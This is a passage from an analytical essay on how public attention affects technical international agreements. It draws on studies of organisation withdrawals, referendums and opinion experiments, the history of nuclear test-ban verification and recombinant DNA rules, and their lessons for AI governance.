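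The apparent effect of founders leaving may also come mostly from other causes. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, did not sign its renewed treaty in 1982, and the council ceased to exist in 1990. By then new technology and tin from non-members had made it nearly impossible to keep the price up, which was the council's purpose. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas accept that in cases like this the departure may be a symptom of decline.

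Most surprisingly, they associate the departure of economically powerful members with longer survival of the organisation. The case histories give this some support. The United States announced in 1983 that it was leaving UNESCO, complaining of its budget, and came back twenty years later, saying the organisation had reformed. When it left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in the mid-1990s, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget, cut staff and restructured. The United States stayed away, but Britain and Germany decided to remain because of the reforms. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. All 12 survived, and it rejoined six.

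The statistical evidence for the claim is weak. The coefficient is about −37, which would reduce the risk of death to practically nothing. A Cox model typically produces a number like this when a group contains no deaths, in this case organisations in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. The data contain only about 100 such exits, and at the average rate fewer than one organisation in 100 dies in a given year, so one would expect no deaths even if the exits made no difference. It is safer to conclude that organisations usually outlive the departure of a powerful member, since five of the 51 that experienced one eventually died.

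One of those five was the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that mined the ore used to make aluminium. It collapsed after the exit of Australia, which mined 30% of the world's bauxite. An association of producers is little use without the largest one, whereas UNESCO could still run schools and heritage programmes without American money, though fewer of them. An agreement to limit what frontier AI developers do would probably resemble the bauxite association, since it too would depend on covering most of the market.

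### Votes on international cooperation

Withdrawals are decisions by governments, but voters also decide on international cooperation in referendums. De Vries and colleagues counted 84 such referendums between 1972 and 2019, in countries as different as Brazil, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Most concerned European integration, and about a third concerned other matters, such as NATO, trade agreements, the United Nations and international courts. Governments have held more of these votes in recent decades and lost more of them. Since 2010 voters have rejected new or continued cooperation about half the time.

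That doesn't mean a typical agreement would have an even chance if voters were asked, because very few agreements go to a referendum and those that do are mostly large, contested and about sovereignty. Some countries' constitutions require a vote, while elsewhere a government calls one to settle a quarrel or opponents gather enough signatures to force one. These routes all favour subjects that people already argue about. The count also combines votes on joining with votes on leaving, although, as in Putnam's theory, an agreement already in force has the advantage of being the status quo.

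### What the counts leave out

An organisation counts as alive in these data if it has at least three member states, a secretariat and a plenary meeting at least once every ten years. A body could meet these criteria without having done anything useful for decades. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) cites an estimate by the political scientist Julia Gray that only half of international economic organisations function and the rest are dead or hollowed-out "zombies". Most of the statistics therefore cannot distinguish agreements that governments kept from those they hollowed out, and they overstate how well cooperation lasts.

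None of the survival models includes a measure of salience, either. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes the long lives of technical organisations partly to the low political salience of their work. This is plausible, but if these bodies lasted because the public paid them no attention, their survival may reflect the permissive consensus, and we can't infer from their record what would happen if that attention grew. The nearest thing to a test is indirect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report from their earlier work that nationalism did not predict withdrawals between 1975 and 2014, whereas divergence from the other members' preferences did, but that period ends before the Brexit referendum.

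The definition also excludes most of the forms in which specialists now cooperate. The Basel Committee would not qualify, because its members are central banks and supervisors, not states. Nor would a memorandum between two agencies, a network of government laboratories without a secretariat, or a company's pledge. Most AI agreements since 2023 fall into one of these groups. The data contain no informal bodies, so the strong result for large secretariats doesn't show that such arrangements are doomed. Debre and Dijkstra quote a study by Vabulas and Duncan Snidal that found informal intergovernmental organisations "remarkably durable". Debre and Dijkstra's sample includes the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology for 42 countries with a staff of 13. It still existed at the end of the study, though formal survival is weak evidence that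 an informal body still works.

Despite these faults, counting agreements helps researchers avoid overestimating the danger of public attention from famous cases. Suppose governments have concluded 1,000 technical agreements. Of the 100 that attract public attention, 20 collapse, and of the 900 that nobody notices, 90 collapse. Attention doubles the risk of collapse from 10% to 20%, but four in five agreements still survive it. Historians and journalists, however, write about dramatic cases. They may cover all 20 public collapses, five of the agreements that held, and none of the 90 that quietly disappeared. Their readers would see 20 failures in 25 cases and conclude that attention usually makes agreements collapse.

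The League of Nations has probably led people to overestimate how often international organisations die after members withdraw. It shrank from 58 members to 23 before it dissolved in 1946, and it is the example that comes to mind when a country leaves an organisation today. But few organisations' deaths follow withdrawals, and few large organisations die. Dijkstra and Debre found that 10% of major organisations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. A well-documented case can still show, step by step, how attention changed an agreement, but not how often that happens. Adding more famous cases doesn't help if they became famous for the same reason.

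### Experiments on public opinion

Statistics on organisations also can't separate the effect of public criticism from the effect of the failings that prompted it. Survey experiments can, because researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a text and then ask everyone the same question. The groups are alike on average, so any consistent difference in their answers comes from the text.

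*Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) reports an experiment with almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents read statements about one of five bodies: the European Union, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United Nations, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The statements praised or criticised the body's procedures or results, and came from national governments, civil society groups or the body itself. The experiment measured legitimacy, meaning how far people think an organisation uses its authority appropriately.

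Criticism moved opinion more than praise did. This gives political entrepreneurs, whatever subject they choose, an advantage over whoever has to defend an agreement. Messages from governments and civil society groups also moved opinion more than the organisations' messages about themselves. Dellmuth and Tallberg attribute this to credibility, since an organisation has an obvious interest in looking good. If so, winning over the public probably isn't how large secretariats have lasted so long. Debre and Dijkstra's examples suggest that they work behind the scenes instead. When the United States stopped funding the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, for instance, the agency lobbied other governments for larger contributions and kept going.

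The experiment also helps show whether people care how officials reach an agreement or only what it achieves. Earlier research, including work by Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer that Dellmuth and Tallberg cite, had found that both procedure and performance can shape attitudes to political institutions. In the experiment, messages about procedure and messages about performance each had an effect. Opponents of a quietly negotiated agreement can therefore attack the way a few specialists settled it, even if it is working well when the public first hears of it. The experiment does not show whether a more open procedure would have protected such an agreement, because it changed what people read about existing organisations, not how those organisations worked.

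Messages were more often effective for the IMF, NAFTA and the WTO than for the European Union and the United Nations, possibly because people have firmer opinions about the last two. If familiarity does protect an institution, a technical agreement that hardly anyone has heard of should be more vulnerable than any of the five, since the first thing most people learn about it may be an accusation. However, nobody tested an agreement that obscure.

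Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication by Domestic Elites*, used two further experiments in two countries to study the effects of what political parties say about NATO and the United Nations. American respondents did not simply follow their party. Republican messages had most influence on Republicans who already thought well of international cooperation and did not sway those who cared little for it. A party leader who turns against an agreement may therefore reduce support most among people who already favoured it.

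All these experiments measure opinion shortly after people read a message. In a real campaign, the other side answers and people forget. A fall in perceived legitimacy also has to affect an election, a legislature or a minister's decisions before it changes an agreement. The experiments thus support the claim that what leaders say can turn people against an institution, but they do not test whether this opposition goes on to change agreements.

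### Public preferences on AI rules

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or to technology companies, and worked at national or international level. These features varied randomly and independently, so researchers can estimate how much each one affects a proposal's chance of being chosen.

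Safety had the largest effect. Proposals that put it first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that favoured innovation, or roughly 56% against 44%. Government authority and international rules were each only about three points more popular than the alternatives. Even the less popular versions scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so most people wanted some kind of regulation and were not very particular about its form.

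The averages combine different national preferences. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. This means that neither of the two countries whose participation matters most for frontier AI favoured an international approach. Support for that approach was stronger for military uses of AI than for policing or the workplace, which suggests that the subject of an agreement may affect its reception as much as whether it is national or international.

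On this evidence, greater salience would help rules that people see as protecting them, at least at first. People who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally put more weight on safety, so a serious accident could strengthen the demand for strict rules. Left-right ideology did not affect their choices, and no party yet seems to be closely associated with the issue, so a political entrepreneur could still take it up.

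But the respondents chose between short hypothetical descriptions after reading a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. Nobody told them that a rule would eliminate jobs or that a rival country would ignore it. The campaign against American bank capital rules attacked a safety measure by warning about consumer prices, and opponents of an AI agreement could do the same. It would not take much criticism to erase a three-point lead for international rules. The preference for safety is firmer, but it would help an agreement only a little if opponents said that they favoured safety too and objected only to the method.

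## Nuclear arms control: from expert reports to contested treaties

Security organisations cease to exist at a higher rate than other international organisations, and nuclear weapons may be the hardest subject for an agreement, because a state that keeps its word while a rival cheats could lose a war. Even so, specialists have done the groundwork for most attempts to limit these weapons. Much of that work concerned the narrow problem of telling whether another country has exploded a bomb underground. Scientists have worked on this problem since 1958. Heads of government have at times followed the figures closely, but at other times the work has drawn little attention.

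### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official in his department, how the world might control atomic energy. Acheson's committee assigned the technical work to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The board, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, drafted a plan in about two months, and the State Department published it in late March as a basis for discussion.

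The plan started from the fact that most of the steps in producing atomic energy for peaceful use are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would struggle to tell one purpose from the other. The consultants therefore wanted an international authority to own and run the dangerous activities itself, including the mines and the plants that made bomb material. If a government seized a plant, other countries would know at once. The consultants estimated that other countries would then have about a year before that government could build enough bombs to be a serious threat. The report did not say what they should do in that year. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan* that the board thought punishment was a political matter, not one for technical advisers.

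President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal at the United Nations, largely because of Congress, where many feared giving away atomic secrets. Baruch promised senators in writing that he would disclose nothing without safeguards, and their committee chairman offered to confirm him without a hearing. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report already public. He added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions, but Truman approved them.

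The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic bombs, destroy them within three months, and then set up controls. He rejected any limit on the veto. The United States insisted that safeguards be working before it gave up its own bombs, and would not say when that would be. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks dragged on until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

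In Putnam's terms, Baruch's additions made the plan easier to approve in Washington but harder in Moscow. The plan would probably have failed even without them. Wu argues that the Soviet government feared foreigners having authority on its territory, and that the United States, which had discharged nearly 7 million soldiers by April 1946, feared military inferiority. The consultants' original version would have raised both fears.

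The plan belongs under "abandoned" on the outcome scale, but it is weak evidence about quiet agreements because governments never agreed to it and the atomic bomb was already highly salient when the experts began. Salience even helped at first. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that such radical schemes can win wide support, even from sceptics, but that this support can be "tenuous and fleeting". One technical idea from the 1946 report lasted much longer. In an extract in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Rosenthal and Stern trace the inspections that now give early warning of diverted nuclear material back to that report.

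### The experts' agreement of 1958

In 1954 a huge American nuclear test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat with fallout and killed one of the crew. Public alarm over fallout then made a test ban a serious proposal. The United States wanted a monitoring system before any political deal, and the Soviet Union wanted the deal first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower suggested that scientists work out what monitoring could achieve. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but agreed to the proposal in May.

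The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Tests in the air or the sea caused little argument, because they can be detected by their sound waves and radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion can be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves, and the experts had measurements from just one, an American test called Rainier. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT, compared with about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb.

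Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe how the delegations settled on a network. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to 1 kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. Both sides agreed to recommend his system, which would identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

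That left the other 10%, between 20 and 100 events a year that might be earthquakes or bombs. Western delegates wanted every one inspected, while the Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The experts did not settle this, and according to the National Security Archive, their report was also ambiguous about who would work at the posts. They did agree about instruments, but their agreement did not address the points on which their governments were furthest apart.

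### New data and the big hole

The United States exploded several more devices underground in October 1958, just before diplomatic talks began. In January 1959 its negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, based on the new measurements, the agreed network would reliably identify explosions only from about 20 kilotons upwards. A 5-kiloton explosion seemed to produce a weaker signal than the experts had assumed, so it would be hidden among smaller earthquakes, which are far more common than large ones.

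Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959, as Technical Working Group 2. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows how they drew different lines through the same few explosions. If *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons, the two versions were:

American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a 1-kiloton test, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the disagreement was widest for the small tests that were hardest to detect. It affected estimates of how many earthquakes a year were bigger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The experts of 1958 had estimated 10,000, but the Americans now said 25,000, and the Soviet delegation ended up at 3,000.

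Some of the arguments were reasonable. The Soviet seismologists left out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, and the Americans answered that nobody should discard valid readings for being inconvenient. Other arguments were legalistic. The Soviet side dismissed the new data because the American seismographs did not exactly match the 1958 specification, although the Americans said no existing instrument did.

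A theory from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the negotiations harder. A bomb exploded in a tight hole permanently deforms the surrounding rock, but in a large enough cavity the rock would spring back. The physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like one of 1 kiloton. The Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it.

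An American panel estimated that the reduction was probably closer to a factor of ten, and the method proved hard to carry out. American researchers planned a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons and expected it to cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American instructions did not tell anyone to disagree. Not all the Americans were trying to prevent a ban. Hans Bethe, who had long argued for one, presented the cavity theory alongside Latter, who opposed one. The data were limited enough to allow both interpretations, and each delegation mostly chose the one that suited its government.

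Later research supported the optimists. An American seismologist had told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at approximately zero, because they had learned that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size. Richards and Zavales conclude that the network the experts agreed on in 1958 would have performed about ten times better than the United States then required. Nobody built it, so the experts' agreement also counts as abandoned.

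Public attention made an ordinary scientific correction dangerous, although it had not produced the new data and few voters probably had a view on seismographs. The Soviet government treated the 1958 report as binding because reopening it endangered the ban. American opponents of a ban, above all the physicist Edward Teller, cited the correction as proof that the Soviet Union could cheat.

### Twenty inspections or three

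By 1960 the argument was mainly about the number of inspections. The United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons, and asked for roughly 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. It calculated the number of inspections by assuming that inspecting 30% of unidentified events would deter cheating. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold, on condition that both sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests, but it did not accept an inspection quota. In 1961 it offered three inspections.

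The same explosion produces stronger seismic waves in some kinds of rock than in others. The threshold of magnitude 4.75 later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, so the Soviet negotiators had accepted a much tighter limit for their own country without anyone knowing it.

As seismology improved, the United States asked for fewer inspections. Researchers discovered that they had overestimated the number of Soviet earthquakes, and by August 1962 they expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above the threshold. That winter President Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 inspections and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. The two governments also discussed putting sealed automatic seismometers on Soviet soil. The United States thought seven might be enough, and the Soviet Union would accept three. Better science could not raise the Soviet figures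 because the Soviet objection was to spying.

The talks broke off on 31 January 1963. That day, Teller told Republicans in Congress that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Richards and Zavales judge that a complete ban would have lacked the votes in the Senate even if the two governments had agreed on a number of inspections.

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a ban limited to tests they could monitor without entering each other's territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and has no verification provisions. The American military chiefs supported it on several conditions, including a continuing programme of underground tests. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

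The treaty dealt with fallout, which the public had feared. It counts as kept, and even France and China, which refused to sign, eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. But it did little to slow the development of weapons, since six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The result was a narrowed version of the complete ban that the experts of 1958 were meant to make possible.

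### Seismologists and sailors

Seismology benefited from the failure. Barth reports that the US Defense Department raised government funding for the field more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. The group did not have to judge whether the resulting system would be good enough to police a ban. Richards and Zavales consider that a political question, which governments had wrongly put to technical experts in the 1950s.

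The group designed a global network and organised trials in 1984 and 1991, which drew little notice outside the profession. A third, much larger trial began in 1995, designed to use about 20 clusters of seismometers and 30 single stations. Its planners expected it to detect smaller events than experts in 1960 had thought possible with a much denser network. When governments started negotiating a complete test ban in January 1994, they had something close to a working prototype. They adopted it and added sensors for radioactive particles and for sound in the air and the sea. On the outcome scale, the group's work counts as strengthened.

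American and Soviet naval officers also kept the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 working through the late Cold War. It followed collisions between an American destroyer and Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. It set no minimum distance because the negotiators could not agree on one. Officers from the two navies met every year to review recent incidents. The agreement renewed automatically every three years and needed no Senate vote, so opponents had few occasions to attack it.

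The agreement survived a 1985 quarrel over the killing of an American officer in East Germany, which delayed the annual meeting, and a 1988 incident in which Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. It counts as a case of compliance, but Downs and colleagues' warning about undemanding agreements applies here, since neither navy wanted accidental collisions and the rules required little of either.

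### A treaty that works without being in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, including those underground. The Geneva conference decides by consensus, which India blocked in August 1996. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. India also objected to the clause on entry into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries, so any one of them can hold up the treaty.

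The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999. Republican leaders had left it in committee for two years and then scheduled a vote at short notice. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads. The treaty needed 67 votes and got 48, with 51 against. Although it had become a party dispute, it was not very salient to the public. Polls at the time showed large majorities of Americans in favour, but there is little sign that many of them cared enough to vote against a senator who opposed it.

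Although the vote stopped ratification, the United States remained a signatory, kept to the testing moratorium it had begun in 1992, and continued to support the monitoring network. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, during its war in Ukraine, saying that it was only matching the American position. It also remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did.

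At the end of October 2025, President Trump told the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Later statements by senior officials did not clear up what Trump meant. Experts interviewed in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. According to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026), Russia also threatened to resume testing, and both Russia and China denied Trump's accusation that they were already testing.

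The dispute then returned to whether small or muffled nuclear tests can be detected. Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the available seismic data as inconclusive. The treaty allows short-notice inspections to settle such cases, but only once it is in force. On 30 September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada and said the purpose was to improve detection of low-yield tests (NNSA 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported that the experiment imitated a muffled nuclear explosion, the problem Latter had raised in 1959.

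By October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures, and no country was openly violating it. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counted 179 ratifications, but nine countries whose ratification the treaty needs had still not ratified it, among them the United States, Russia and China. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for such visits. They could partly substitute for the missing inspections.

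The treaty doesn't fit the outcome scale well. It is nearly the opposite of "hollowed out", because it is not in force, yet its instruments work better than its negotiators expected and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century. "Narrowed" is the closest fit, because the monitoring and the restraint on testing have lasted but the inspections have never begun.

### Great-power relations as a rival explanation

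Relations between Washington and Moscow could explain most of this history without reference to public attention. The Baruch Plan failed as the Cold War began. The 1963 treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments into wanting better relations. The 1996 treaty came after the Soviet collapse, and Russia withdrew its ratification when relations were at their worst in decades. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who hold that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

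This explanation accounts well for when governments were willing to negotiate and why inspections mattered so much, since allies would not have haggled over whether to allow three inspections or twenty. It explains less well what they agreed to. Better relations in 1963 should have made it easier to ban every kind of test, but the treaty covered only the kinds that each side could detect from outside the other's territory and that the Senate would agree to ban. Hostility between Washington and Moscow also cannot easily explain why the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, months before Russia ratified it. That failure looks more like what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a government signs an agreement but cannot get it ratified at home.

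The seismologists and the naval officers carried on through the early 1980s, when relations were dreadful. Obscurity may have helped, but their arrangements also took away no weapons, and such low stakes could explain both why the arrangements lasted and why so few people paid attention to them. The 1963 treaty helps to separate the effects of stakes and attention, because it was negotiated under intense public attention, let both sides go on developing weapons underground, and has lasted for more than sixty years. In this field, how much the great powers have to give up seems to matter more than how many people are watching. Attention most clearly affected the treaty's terms, since fear of fallout pushed tests underground, where they remained legal because of concerns about cheating.

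## Biotechnology: laboratory rules that held and crop rules that split

In the 1970s molecular biologists wrote a technical agreement about experiments that almost no government had considered regulating. They wrote it mainly for themselves, whereas the nuclear scientists of 1958 had written theirs for two rival governments. Politicians and the public took up the issue within eighteen months, but the laboratory rules have lasted half a century. Europe and the United States have had different rules for crops made with the same techniques since the 1990s.

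Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. They use some enzymes to cut the DNA at particular points and others to join the pieces. A carrier, such as a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, then takes the joined DNA into a living cell, which copies it each time it divides. A bacterium given the human insulin gene can make human insulin. Researchers in California had the basic method working in bacteria by 1973.

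Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether the altered bacterium could infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked biologists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work until they could meet.

### What Asilomar agreed

About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers, officials and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and listed experiments to put off.

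| Estimated risk | Main precautions, added to those above | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals, in the safest available bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria | DNA from mammals and birds |
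| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered exhaust air | Some work with organisms that cause disease |
| Too high for existing facilities | Defer the experiment | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product |

The new idea was for geneticists to breed weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, so that even a spill would probably do no harm. The participants expected these strains to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

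Berg and colleagues admitted in the statement that the ratings were largely guesswork. Very little was known about how laboratory bacteria fared in nature, or whether added DNA would help them survive. They therefore called the ratings interim, expected to raise or lower them as evidence came in, and proposed yearly meetings to review them. They also wanted protection to be strictest at the start.

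### Guidelines tied to grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and banned several kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of a modified organism into the environment.

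NIH enforced the laboratory rules through its grants. A university that broke them could lose its funding, but a company that paid for its own research could legally ignore them. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the approval he needed, and NIH withdrew part of his funding.

### The Cambridge hearings

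On the day NIH released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on them. Harvard University wanted to convert a laboratory for P3 work, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long criticized Harvard. *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), MIT's film of the hearings, shows him telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room did not understand their abbreviations.

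After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5-4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account by critics of the research. The council also set up a review board. The city manager wrote in a letter, City of Cambridge (1976), that he had rejected advice to fill the board with supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens, and had instead chosen residents with no declared side.

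The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Vellucci proposed a complete ban when the council met in February. The ban failed, and he then voted with everyone else for the board's proposal.

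The ordinance (Cambridge City Council, 1977) made the NIH guidelines and any later amendments local law, and added a few requirements, such as a safety manual for each institution. It also covered private laboratories, so within the city it closed the largest gap in the federal rules. When NIH later relaxed its guidelines, the local rules could be relaxed without another vote, much as an adjustment clause allows.

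Cambridge had discontent, a political entrepreneur and an opening to act, and the agreement came out stronger. The review board was probably much of the reason. Its members had no stake in the research and questioned the specialists for months, so opponents could not easily dismiss its verdict as Harvard's. The council also had less to decide than a national legislature, because it could stop the experiments only within the city.

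Some scientists now credit the hearings with making Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology, according to WGBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1982, and *From Controversy to Cure* reports that Vellucci said at the ribbon-cutting that he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes". Clear rules may have reassured investors. But Harvard and MIT were already in the city, and the industry also grew quickly around San Francisco, so having good universities nearby probably mattered more.

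### Failed bills and looser rules

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission with authority over private as well as public research. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against it. They had new evidence from a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic pathogen by accident. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that September, and none of the others became law.

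Researchers at NIH then tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to the result. They found it far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH revised the guidelines in 1978, lowering many containment levels and adding more members of the public to its advisory committee. By the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. In 1982 the committee considered making the guidelines voluntary and decided against it.

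The guidelines count as kept on the outcome scale. Their limits became much looser, which would normally count as narrowing. But the agreement was to match precautions to risk, and the estimated risk had fallen.

The guidelines survived partly because NIH could revise them without Congress. NIH had said in the original text that it expected to make revisions, so a change did not look like a retreat. Cambridge had also given its critics a role without writing a rival set of rules. Above all, the evidence was reassuring. The guidelines burdened researchers less each year, which gave researchers less reason to resist them, and Downs and colleagues would expect good compliance with rules that require little. If a serious laboratory infection had occurred in 1977, NIH could have tightened the rules quickly, but Congress might well have taken them over.

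NIH now proposes to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, would extend the rules beyond modified organisms to natural pathogens and toxins that could endanger human health, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. Compliance would still be a condition of funding, but an institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its biomedical laboratory research with such hazards, whoever pays for it. Each institution would also have to give a written assurance for NIH to approve, which a comparison of the two texts lists as new (NIH, 2026). If the final version resembles the draft, it will strengthen the agreement.

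### Out of the laboratory

The ban on releasing modified organisms had to end if biotechnology was to be useful to farmers. In 1983 NIH approved a small field trial by Steven Lindow and a colleague at the University of California, Berkeley. They had removed a gene from a bacterium that helps ice form on leaves, hoping the altered strain would displace the natural one and protect potatoes from frost.

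The activist Jeremy Rifkin and his Foundation on Economic Trends sued, and a federal judge stopped the field trial in May 1984. An appeals court agreed in 1985 that NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. NIH had expertise in laboratory infections but little in ecology, and it had no authority over companies. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company with a similar product, needed permission only from the Environmental Protection Agency, which later fined it for injecting the bacteria into trees on its roof before it had a permit. Both groups ran their field trials in April 1987 despite vandals, and no harm followed.

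By then the White House had settled who should regulate what. The Coordinated Framework of June 1986 held that existing laws were sufficient and that agencies should look at what a product does rather than how it was made. The Department of Agriculture would deal with plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency with pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration with food and medicines. Congress did not have to vote on the arrangement. It suited companies, but it also reflected a common view among biologists that a modified tomato differs little from an ordinary one.

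The European Community chose the opposite starting point. Its 1990 directive covered any organism whose genes people had altered in ways that do not occur naturally, and required approval before anyone released one. A company applied in one country, but if other member countries objected, the members' governments had to vote. This directive was also technical, and few voters noticed it for several years.

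### The European moratorium

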